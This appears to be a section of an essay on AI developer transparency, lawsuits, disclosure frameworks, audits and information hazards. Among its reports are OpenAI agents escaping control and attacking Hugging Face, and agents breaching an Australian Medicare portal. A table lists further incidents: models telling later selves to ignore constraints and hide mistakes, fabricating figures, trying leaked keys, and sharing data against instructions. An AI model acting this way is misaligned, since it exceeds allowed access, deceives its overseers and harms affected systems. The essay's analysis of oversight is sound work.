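Regulators and courts usually don't penalise vague praise, because they treat it as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. A company can probably print "Safety is our priority" safely, but it needs test records to support "our latest model passed every test we ran". This gives companies another reason, besides Kerr's, to keep their stated aims vague.

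In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law ("FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents"). The FTC reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigation gives officials access to private records that outsiders would otherwise see years later, if at all, though it doesn't establish that a company broke the law.

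California went further in mid-November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that he was suing OpenAI for misleading and endangering the public. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

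Bonta's case rests on comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it did. He says the company assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. Then hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it days later. It had missed or ignored earlier signs that agents had got out. A claim of constant oversight is specific enough to be shown false, and OpenAI's own account is hard to reconcile with it.

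In the complaint, Bonta also writes that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a number it had not volunteered to the public. He accuses the company of refusing to describe all of these incidents, and of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages. Companies facing a lawsuit often hand over as little as they can, so the refusal doesn't prove that the other incidents were serious. But it can't be explained by a lack of results to share, as another organisation's silence might be, because OpenAI evidently has a list of the incidents.

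Bonta is an elected official with a case to win, and he makes his allegations "on information and belief", which means his lawyers think they are true but haven't yet proved them. His claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth before safety bears most directly on the company's true aim, and the complaint's opening pages support it mostly by inference from the incidents. If the case goes to trial, emails and meeting notes might support or undermine that claim, as Brockman's diary did for some of Musk's claims.

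### Warnings as evidence in court

Bonta uses both OpenAI's assurances and its warnings against it. He argues that the company could have foreseen this AI-powered cyberattack because it had been talking about such attacks for nearly a decade.

A group of non-profits including Public Citizen relies on the same kind of evidence in a more ambitious lawsuit. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, according to Claims Journal's "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development". They want the court to use California's law against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite statements by the companies' leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

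Courts usually exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. They make an exception for an opponent's own statements, so a chief executive's interview can become evidence against the company. The companies' warnings are good evidence that they knew of a possible danger. They are weaker evidence of how large it is, for the reasons that apply to Hubinger's 10%.

A company in this position can stand by its warnings and concede that it knowingly went ahead, or call them exaggerated and invite investors and regulators to ask why it made them. It could also answer that it warned about the whole field and believes the danger would be greater if careful companies left. Anthropic has made roughly this argument for years.

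To sue under California's unfair competition law, the non-profits, unlike Bonta, must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice. This requirement has applied to private parties since 2004, and it is hard to meet when the lawsuit concerns a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

Whatever the court decides, the suit makes future warnings more credible, because an executive who repeats one now gives people trying to shut the company down something to use against it. Before the suit, such warnings mainly impressed investors. Some executives will respond by saying less, and their silence will be harder to interpret.

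### What OpenAI chose to report

OpenAI promised to set disclosure rules for itself after outsiders revealed an incident it had not reported. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on DSEwiki, a dormant German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that it had known about the activity and had not reported it (Forlini, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026), and it promised the rules within weeks.

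It kept that promise on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. (Misalignment is OpenAI's word for behaviour that departs from what people intended.) Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, explain the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organisations, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong to keep a case quiet can take it to senior leadership.

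The most demanding part is OpenAI's intention to publish whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated the behavior" (quoted in Pearl, 2026, *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*). A company that waits for an explanation can hold back an awkward case indefinitely by continuing to investigate. Publishing early also exposes the company to the worst interpretation of an incident that may turn out to be trivial, so an organisation that cared only about its image would be less likely to commit to doing so.

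OpenAI published six cases along with the framework. The last column below is an inference from where each model acted.

| What the models did | Who outside OpenAI might hold a trace |
|---|---|
| Wrote notes telling their later selves to ignore constraints, in 27 summaries | Nobody |
| Told their later selves to hide mistakes and invent missing data | Nobody |
| Looked for leaked access keys, tried one, then made up the figures they couldn't find | Possibly the service the key belonged to |
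| Uploaded data to public websites in order to cite it as a source | Possibly the hosting sites |
| Used an internal software store as a message board | Nobody |
| Shared a workbook through a public website, against instructions | Possibly the hosting site |

In the second case, a model being trained to become GPT-5.6 Sol left itself advice to be transparent only if asked, which Pearl uses as a headline. Details like this make OpenAI's training look bad, and the company had nothing obvious to gain by inventing them, so there is little reason to doubt that the cases happened.

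In *Not solved*, The Next Web's Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it publishes because decisions about AI need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". Outsiders can read these reports, but they can't tell whether the examples are typical, because they can't examine the training logs to see whether there were 27 such summaries or 2,700. The researchers who studied DSEwiki could check for themselves because the agents had posted on someone else's website.

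OpenAI says the six reports cover behaviour it observed in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, eleven months before publication. Perhaps a model misbehaved in October and nobody noticed until spring. A deadline that starts only when an employee flags a case would not shorten a delay like that.

### The Medicare breach

A week after OpenAI published its framework, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare Statistics Portal in June. The portal holds data about the country's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said that nobody believed at that stage that it had accessed personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

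OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach only in September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, reports Albanese's complaint about the delay. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reports that he also told Sam Altman directly that he was disappointed, and that three other government systems may have been affected.

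OpenAI either knew about the breach in June and withheld it from the victim for about three months, or found out much later, which would mean its monitoring was far worse than its assurances suggested. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when somebody at OpenAI first recognised the breach, and a press release can't settle that. The government may also have caused some of the delay before the public heard. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

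OpenAI's new framework would not necessarily have produced a faster warning. A breach of a foreign government's website is a complex case involving another organisation, and the framework sets no fixed deadline for such cases. The rules are therefore stricter for incidents inside OpenAI's own systems than for those where somebody else most urgently needs to know. Delaying public disclosure can be reasonable, because publishing the details of a security hole before the owner has closed it helps attackers, but OpenAI should tell the website's owner at once.

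In October OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI rated two of them critical and did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. That brought the published total to 19, compared with the "over 80" losses of control in California's complaint. The figures may cover different things, since a model that lies in a summary hasn't necessarily escaped control. Still, a reader who closely followed OpenAI's voluntary reports would have badly underestimated the number.

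The reports are good evidence of what OpenAI's models do, and some evidence that the company will disclose mildly embarrassing information without a legal order. They don't show how OpenAI weighs such incidents against a launch date. To judge that, a reader would want to know what the company postponed or cancelled after each incident.

### Making gaps visible

A reader of one company's report can easily miss what it leaves out. With a fixed list of questions, every unanswered one shows up as a blank.

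The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best-known list. It has 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, including where it got its training data, how much computing power it used and how people use the finished model. Each company's score is its number of yes answers. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, in December.

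| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | 14 |

Scores rose in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies to submit reports and several disclosed new information in reply. Scores then fell nearly to where they had started. Part of the fall comes from the third edition's harder questions and its addition of new companies such as xAI and DeepSeek. But some companies in both editions also fell a long way, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and the harder questions seem unlikely to explain all of that.

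IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for lowest with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers score in the middle because they want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a high one.

The ranking is weak evidence of a company's honesty or aims. IBM sells mainly to businesses that ask detailed questions before they buy, and it isn't racing to build the most capable model, so it has less to lose from openness than OpenAI does. A company also gets credit for disclosing how much energy a model used, whether or not the figure is right. And as with the White House commitments, a blank may mean that the company didn't do the work or just didn't describe it.

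Medicine has a stronger way of exposing gaps, which is to register clinical trials in advance. Researchers state beforehand which result they will measure, so anyone can check whether they later report a different one or none. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became the rule, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, 2 did. Other things changed over those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop from 57% to 8%, but the drop suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasise.

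None of the three AI laws requires developers to register each safety test before running it. If one did, a company could no longer publish only the tests that went well, and readers could apply the logic of unravelling to every registered test without a published result.

### Insiders

Outsiders can compare documents, but usually only an employee knows that a published claim is false. Until 2024, former OpenAI employees could lose money by saying so. That May, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to the shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the promise.

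Piper's report revealed that a public complaint could cost former staff most of their savings. Their years of silence, which a reader could earlier have taken as a mild sign that all was well, therefore meant almost nothing. The few exceptions were stronger evidence of concern, because an employee who was only slightly unhappy would not have given up so much money. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

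SB 53 protects some employees who report their company to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The employee must reasonably believe that the company is breaking the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell whoever uses it what they are doing in response.

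However, late amendments narrowed who qualifies for this protection, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law now covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors are excluded, and an engineer on another team who sees evidence of danger may be too. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime or violation. The gap is widest for conduct that is dangerous but legal, which includes much of what worries people about AI.

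Neither law offers much protection to staff who talk to journalists, such as those who told Axios in November that some internal models were too dangerous to release. The legal route is to report to officials, who may investigate but will seldom publish what they hear. This is sensible for secrets that could help someone build a weapon. It is less satisfactory when an employee wants to correct a public statement, because the people who believed the statement are the last to learn that it was wrong.

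Insiders are also the most likely source of evidence about aims. An employee who attended a launch meeting knows whether anyone proposed a delay and what the executives said. One person's account of a meeting is unreliable, as Sutskever's second-hand evidence about Altman showed, so regulators who receive a report need the power to ask for the minutes.

### Who checks the checkers

Outside evaluators already test many models before release, but they usually see only what the developer lets them see. An audit instead checks whether the company did what it says it did, which requires access to its records and staff. SB 1047 would have made large developers hire an auditor every year. SB 53 only makes them disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, so a company can comply by reporting that none did. Under the EU's code, developers should get independent evaluations of the riskiest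 models unless they can't find a qualified evaluator or the model closely resembles one already judged safe.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, started an institute in January 2026 to promote audits of frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited review of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. Most audits in other industries assume some cooperation, so the highest level would be slow and expensive to build, but only that level could support an agreement between rivals to slow AI development.

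An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested an alternative in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, although the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

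Smokestack emissions are easier to measure than an AI developer's precautions, and far fewer people are able to audit those precautions, but the same remedy applies to both. Anthropic partly adopts it by planning a yearly outside review of its compliance, with a trust that can approve the reviewer. Paying the reviewer from a common fund and having a second team repeat part of the work would go further.

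What an auditor learns also depends on the question. Checking whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time would confirm something anyone can already observe. To find out what Anthropic gave up by delaying for six weeks, an auditor would have to see when the chips and data for the next model were ready, and what the company had planned before announcing the delay.

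## When is the harm of disclosure a good reason for silence?

An organisation that won't open its records to an auditor, or that wants a critic to keep quiet, usually says that disclosure would do harm. Sometimes that is true, and people can sincerely believe it even when it isn't.

### The puppy charity

Jessica Taylor, who wrote "The AI Timelines Scam", examined this answer in "Dialogue on Appeals to Consequences" (2019). In the dialogue, an invented charity, People Against Drowning Puppies, says it saved 2,170 puppies last year and spent $1.2 million, or $553 per puppy. Carter, a critic, has talked to former employees and calculates that it saved only 138, at about $8,700 each. Quinn, a supporter, replies that it is bad to say this whether or not it is true, because the charity does good work and deserves donations, and Carter's figure will reduce donations, so more puppies will drown.

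In logic, an appeal to consequences usually means treating a claim as false because it would be bad if it were true. In *Appeals to Consequences*, Jeff Kaufman (2019) points out that Taylor uses the term more broadly, to include the argument that people shouldn't say something because saying it would do harm. Quinn never says Carter's figure is wrong, so evidence about puppies doesn't seem to answer the objection.

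The harm of Carter's remark depends on the figure in dispute, which is how many puppies the charity saves. Suppose donors who leave the charity would give their $1.2 million to another one that saves a puppy for every $2,000, or 600 in total. If the first charity would have saved 2,170 with the same money, 1,570 more puppies drown because of the remark. If it would have saved 138, 462 more are saved because of it. Quinn can therefore call the remark harmful only by assuming that the charity is right.

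Carter tries to explain this without success, because Quinn responds the same way at every stage. When Carter says the charity has been dishonest, Quinn answers that its staff are nice and hard-working, that calling them dishonest is uncivil, and that there would be a rhetorical war if everyone did it. Believing that the charity is good makes criticism of it look harmful, and that apparent harm becomes a reason not to listen to the criticism. A false belief can survive this way for years without anyone lying. Carter adds that people who suppress facts for a good cause should expect others to do the same for theirs, which leaves them little reason to trust what they have heard, including about the charity.

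Taylor's settlement doesn't oblige anyone to say everything they know. People can weigh the consequences privately before they speak, and a community can weigh them when it makes general rules, such as one that puts people's sex lives off limits. Its members can then cite the rule without proving harm each time. But when people are discussing whether a claim is true, they can't rebut it by pointing to the harm of saying it.

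Rules set in advance help readers judge an organisation's silence. A company that decides beforehand which kinds of information to withhold doesn't yet know whether the rule will hide good news or bad. Readers have much more reason for suspicion if the company decides that a kind of information is dangerous only after an embarrassing example turns up.

### A small vaccine study

Kaufman agrees that Carter should speak. Getting people to care whether charities work matters far more than one charity's income, and an evaluator that trusted the inflated figure might send donors to the wrong charity. His complaint is that such a clear case encourages readers to think that nobody ever has a good reason to keep quiet.

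In the example Kaufman offers instead, Carter has run a small study of a new infant vaccine and found more autism in the vaccinated group. Many people already believe that vaccines cause autism, a false belief that has done a lot of harm. A larger study might confirm Carter's result, leading doctors to abandon the vaccine, or it might show that the first result was a fluke. But newspapers might also claim that scientists have finally admitted that vaccines cause autism, parents might then refuse unrelated vaccines, and people might die of measles. Kaufman thinks Carter should inform the Food and Drug Administration, tell other researchers and seek funding for a larger study, but should not take the story to the mainstream press.

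This is a good argument for choosing whom to tell. It requires much less silence than Quinn asked for, because Carter still tells the people who can find out whether the result is real.

Taylor replied in a comment that the study should also make Carter slightly less sure of the accepted view, because other researchers may have found the same thing and hidden it. Suppose 20 teams each run a small study. If the vaccine is harmless, about one team gets an alarming result by chance, and if it is harmful, perhaps ten do. If those teams all stay silent, the public sees the same thing in both cases, but if they all tell the regulator, it can easily distinguish one alarming result from ten.

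One commenter thought Carter and Quinn disagreed because Carter believed their conversation was private and Quinn believed it was public. The commenter argued that in public, people use arguments as weapons in policy fights and reduce subtle points to slogans, so a true statement can do more harm than good, and people need private places to work out what they think. Another commenter replied that private discussion depends on public information, so if everyone simplifies what they publish, friends who meet in private to decide what is true will be reasoning from those simplifications.

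In the same thread, one commenter thought that the prospect of advanced AI makes stopping global warming less worthwhile, but was willing never to say so, because many listeners would respond by dismissing advanced AI. Someone replied that the same policy would suit a person selling Coke to people loyal to Pepsi, since its purpose is to control what the audience concludes. Carter's caution about the vaccine, by contrast, is meant to get the question to people who can answer it. Distinguishing between these purposes seems more useful than distinguishing between public and private disclosure. A company may well have a good reason to tell a regulator about a dangerous flaw before telling its customers, but it probably has no good reason to tell only its allies.

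Another commenter thought that most of the damage comes from people who treat a filtered discussion as complete. If so, speakers who hold something back can undo some of the harm by saying so.

### Dangerous knowledge

Some information is dangerous even if everyone understands it perfectly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. "Information Hazards" (2011) lists the kinds, and three matter most here. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, can be dangerous. So can a general idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, because others then know what to work on. Drawing attention to facts can also be dangerous, even when they are already public. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his group had noticed biological weapons only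 because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is so broad that it includes embarrassment. A poor safety record is therefore an information hazard to the company that has it. Whether a hazard justifies silence depends on who would be harmed by disclosure and what other people would gain by knowing. Some safety organisations keep research secret because they consider it hazardous, and the same test applies to them.

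Silence has sometimes done a lot of good. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had wrongly concluded from their own tests that it wouldn't, and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this slowed the German programme, but publishing would plainly have helped it.

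In 1974, while designing a cipher that later became the American government's standard, IBM's researchers found a powerful new way to attack such ciphers. They strengthened the design against it and, after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), told nobody why. Academic researchers didn't publish the attack until about 1990, so users were protected for some 15 years while potential attackers lacked the method.

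However, because nobody would explain some of the cipher's design choices, many outsiders suspected the NSA of planting a weakness. They were wrong about those choices. But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key, which did make the cipher easier to break, so it was reasonable to distrust the agency in general. Nobody who knew the truth could publicly separate the mistaken suspicion from the real problem with the key without revealing the attack.

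### Publishing a finding without the method

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish the flaws they find. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes the two extreme positions. One is that publishing a flaw shows criminals how to exploit it. The other is that people can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw, and that publicity makes suppliers fix it. Most of the field has settled on telling the supplier first and the public later. The security firm Trail of Bits says good practice is to wait 30 days after a fix becomes available before releasing the technical details (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). This gives users time to install the fix.

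A short delay in disclosure works well for a bug in one program, but much less well for a weakness in the mathematics that millions of programs use, because nobody can replace all those programs in a month.

Babbush and Neven's team at Google found that a future quantum computer could break the codes protecting most cryptocurrencies with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic components. Earlier estimates were about twenty times higher. No such machine exists yet, but changing the codes will take years. Google consulted the US government, then published its estimate in March 2026 but withheld the designs behind it.

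It published a zero-knowledge proof instead of the designs. Such a proof shows that somebody has a solution without revealing it. Trail of Bits illustrates the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers. A reader can verify from the proof that the program ran correctly and gave 5, but can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Babbush and Neven had a particular reason to want proof, because a cryptocurrency has value only while people have confidence in it, so a baseless claim that someone can break its codes is itself a kind of attack.

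The experiment soon ran into trouble when Trail of Bits announced in April that it had forged a better proof than Google's by exploiting bugs in the program that checked the designs. According to the forged proof, its design needed none of the most resource-intensive operations, while Google's needed at least 2.1 million. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Trail of Bits notes that it could find the bugs only because Google had published so much of its code. It also argues that a proof can show that a fix is urgent but can't replace eventually publishing the details, because defenders use them too.

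Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that André Schrottenloher, an outside researcher in France, matched Google's secret designs two months after the company announced them and slightly reduced one of their resource requirements. Gidney, who had found the original improvement, wasn't surprised, because the team had already explained a key technique in an earlier paper about a different algorithm.

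Gidney gives three reasons to expect such secrets to fail. Announcing that one exists attracts people to the problem, knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find, and a ruthless government learns exactly whom to threaten. Gidney now advises, "We should just publish openly."

The first two reasons correspond to Bostrom's hazards of attention and ideas. Leaving out the method removes only the hazard of data. This therefore protects people only if the method is hard to work out even for someone who knows it exists. Gidney's case is a poor guide to how often that is true, because the main ingredient had already been published. IBM's secret lasted far longer, but few academics studied codes in the 1970s, and IBM hadn't announced that it knew something they didn't.

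### What Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

In July 2026 Anthropic published details of two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude. One significantly weakened a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a reduced version of the most widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so it was easy to be open about them.

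The company treated its next discovery very differently. On 5 December it published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government before issuing the statement. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

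They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies will move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

The case for withholding the method is strong. A working attack could help thieves and hostile governments straight away, while defenders need months or years to replace the affected codes. The companies also said what kinds of information they were withholding, so readers can tell that the statement is not a full account. They have brought forward their own move to new codes, which is a burden to them and fits their claim that the problem is serious.

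Even so, a partial disclosure can go badly, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) shows in its account of the week before the statement. On Monday Anthropic published a theoretical attack on the new post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers said was not practical. On Wednesday the NSA urged everyone to upgrade their encryption immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin plunged. By Saturday an American official was telling reporters that people "don't need to hoard food".

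Monday's attack had nothing to do with the secret weaknesses, but readers had no easy way to know that. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, writes that the lack of detail led to increasingly dire speculation. Some feared that banks and much of the internet would be exposed within days or weeks. Even after the companies' statement, outsiders didn't know whether the discoveries broke any code completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it.

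Knodel (2026) argued that week in *How to Respond Not if but When* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That is good advice if everyone involved waits, but once the NSA had told the world to hurry, waiting only prolonged the guessing. The companies could have published Saturday's statement on Wednesday. Attackers would have learned only what they learned three days later anyway, and the public would have known from the start that the two discoveries were unrelated.

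The value of the remaining secrecy depends on how soon someone else finds the same weaknesses. If a hostile group has a 5% chance of finding them each month, the secret has a 70% chance of lasting seven months, until the end of June 2027. If the monthly chance is 30%, that falls to 8%. Two companies separately made discoveries of this kind in recent months, which suggests that the higher figure may be closer, although they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses. In that case secrecy gives people little time to upgrade, and those who can't judge the danger for themselves may waste it by putting off the upgrade.

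Withholding the dates is harder to justify than withholding the method. The companies say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this without the dates. Outsiders have reason to check, since OpenAI took three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Exact dates would hardly help anyone break a code, though they might help a foreign laboratory guess how capable a model has to be to find such weaknesses. The companies could give the dates to an independent inspector now and publish them once the vulnerable systems are gone. Similarly, California's SB 53 lets a developer remove sensitive details from its published safety documents, but requires it to explain in general terms what it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years.

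The companies also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Paul Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, argues in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (2026) that broad restrictions of this kind would hurt defenders, because engineers could use the best models to understand what a new attack means, find the systems it affects and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and universities go without, and fears that public research would wither and leave the subject to the NSA. Grubbs has a stake in the argument because he would lose a valuable tool, but his point about defenders doesn't depend on that.

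Restrictions like these could also recreate Quinn's circle. If only the companies and the NSA can study the weaknesses, everyone else has to take their word that outside study would be too dangerous. A few outside cryptographers with full access could check that claim without publishing the attack.

A secret of this sort should also have an end date. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy can work well in an emergency but gradually corrupts the institutions that rely on it, because it keeps outside experts from correcting their mistakes. Critics have replied that agencies such as the NSA have worked in secret for decades without obviously getting worse. Neither side has much evidence, since secrecy hides the failures that would settle the matter. But an organisation that intends to publish in 2027 has at least some reason to make decisions it can defend then.

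### People who behave worse when watched

Another objection to transparency is that people may shade the truth when they know that everything they write will become public. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued this in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002, giving the examples of employers who write bland references and official reports that play down anything sensitive. She concluded that restoring trust requires us to "reduce deception and lies rather than secrecy". The lectures rely on familiar examples and don't measure how often this happens.

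In "The Wrong Kind of Transparency" (2005), the economist Andrea Prat explained when to expect disclosure to do harm. Prat considers an expert who wants to look competent. In an invented example, a company asks an adviser whether each of its new AI models is safe to launch, and 70% of them are safe. Half of all advisers are competent and always get the answer right. The other half do no better than a coin toss, and no adviser knows which kind they are.

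If all advisers reported honestly, the able ones would say "safe" 70% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Someone who sees only the advice should then put the chance that an adviser is able at 58% if the adviser says "safe" and 38% if the adviser says "dangerous". An adviser whose tests point to danger can therefore look better by saying "safe". Honest advisers would have caught 75% of the dangerous models, but advisers who care only about their reputations catch none.

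The incentive reverses if observers also find out whether the advice was right. An adviser whose tests point to danger has a 56% chance of being right. Observers will think an adviser who turns out to be right is 67% likely to be able, and will know that one who turns out to be wrong isn't able. Reporting the danger then gives the adviser the better expected reputation.

This supports Prat's main conclusion, that showing people the consequences of a decision is useful, while showing them the decision itself can do harm. It also suggests that a company could reduce the harm by keeping its launch discussions private until everyone knows how the model behaved. Such a delay helps less with rare catastrophes, because a reckless launch will usually turn out fine, and observers will then think less of the adviser who warned against it.

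The US Federal Reserve provides some evidence of how disclosure affects discussion. Until 1993, most members of its interest-rate committee didn't know that transcripts of their meetings survived. They then learned of the transcripts, and the Federal Reserve began publishing them with a five-year delay. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat analysed the language of the meetings in "Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC" (2018). After the change, less experienced members came better prepared and used more data, but they also asked fewer questions and were less willing to depart from what others were saying. The researchers judged that the better preparation outweighed the conformity.

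O'Neill was therefore right about the direction of the effect, but in this case it didn't outweigh the benefits of transparency. The five-year delay may have helped. An AI developer could do something similar by letting an auditor read the minutes of its launch meetings at once and the public read them some years later. It would have a much weaker case for withholding its test results, because they concern how the model behaves, not who argued for what.

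### Disclosures that earn too much trust

Disclosure can also mislead people who believe it has protected them. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005). Students guessed how much money was in jars of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw each jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from other students who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers told only some of the guessers about this conflict of interest.

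| What the adviser earned money for | Did the guesser know? | Average advice | Average guess | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | Yes | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| A high guess | No | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| A high guess | Yes | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Advisers exaggerated by another $4 when guessers knew about the conflict of interest. The advisers may have expected guessers to discount the advice, or have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Guessers discounted the advice by only about $2.70 more than they did without disclosure. Disclosure left guessers earning less and advisers earning more.

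The guessers knew that the advice was biased but not by how much, and they didn't allow for the disclosure making the bias worse. Someone who hears a company admit its commercial interest before it praises its own safety work is in much the same position. But this was a laboratory game with small stakes, and advisers who expect to meet the same clients again have more to lose by misleading them.

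Keeping the conflict secret would not remove the bias, since the advice was already biased when guessers didn't know about the conflict. Removing the conflict works better. In "Nothing to Declare" (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest were much more likely to do so if they had to disclose it. Most organisations can't give up their conflicts so easily. An AI developer, for example, can hardly stop wanting to sell its models, but it can let someone else judge them. The researchers in Gujarat took a similar approach when they stopped factories from choosing their own pollution auditors.

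### When candour is punished

The last harm falls on the organisation that discloses. In *Responsible Transparency Consumption* (2016), Jeff Kaufman points out that nearly everything an organisation does stays private unless someone makes the effort to publish it. If an organisation volunteers a failure that nobody would have discovered, and readers respond harshly, both it and other organisations will be less willing to disclose failures in future. Kaufman thinks that readers can safely be harsh where the custom of reporting failures is strong, but should protect the custom where it is weak.

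How much a reported failure distinguishes one developer from the others also depends on how strong the custom of reporting is. Suppose half of all AI developers had a serious failure last year. If 90% of those report it, a developer that reports nothing has only a 9% chance of having had one. If only 20% report it, a silent developer still has a 44% chance, and readers who assume that silent developers had no failures will overestimate how much worse the reporting developers are.

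A commenter on the post said this puts honest people at a disadvantage. Most job references exaggerate, so employers have learned to mark them down. They mark down accurate references too, which makes those candidates look worse than they are. The commenter added that the more everyone expects honesty, the more the first person to exaggerate gains.

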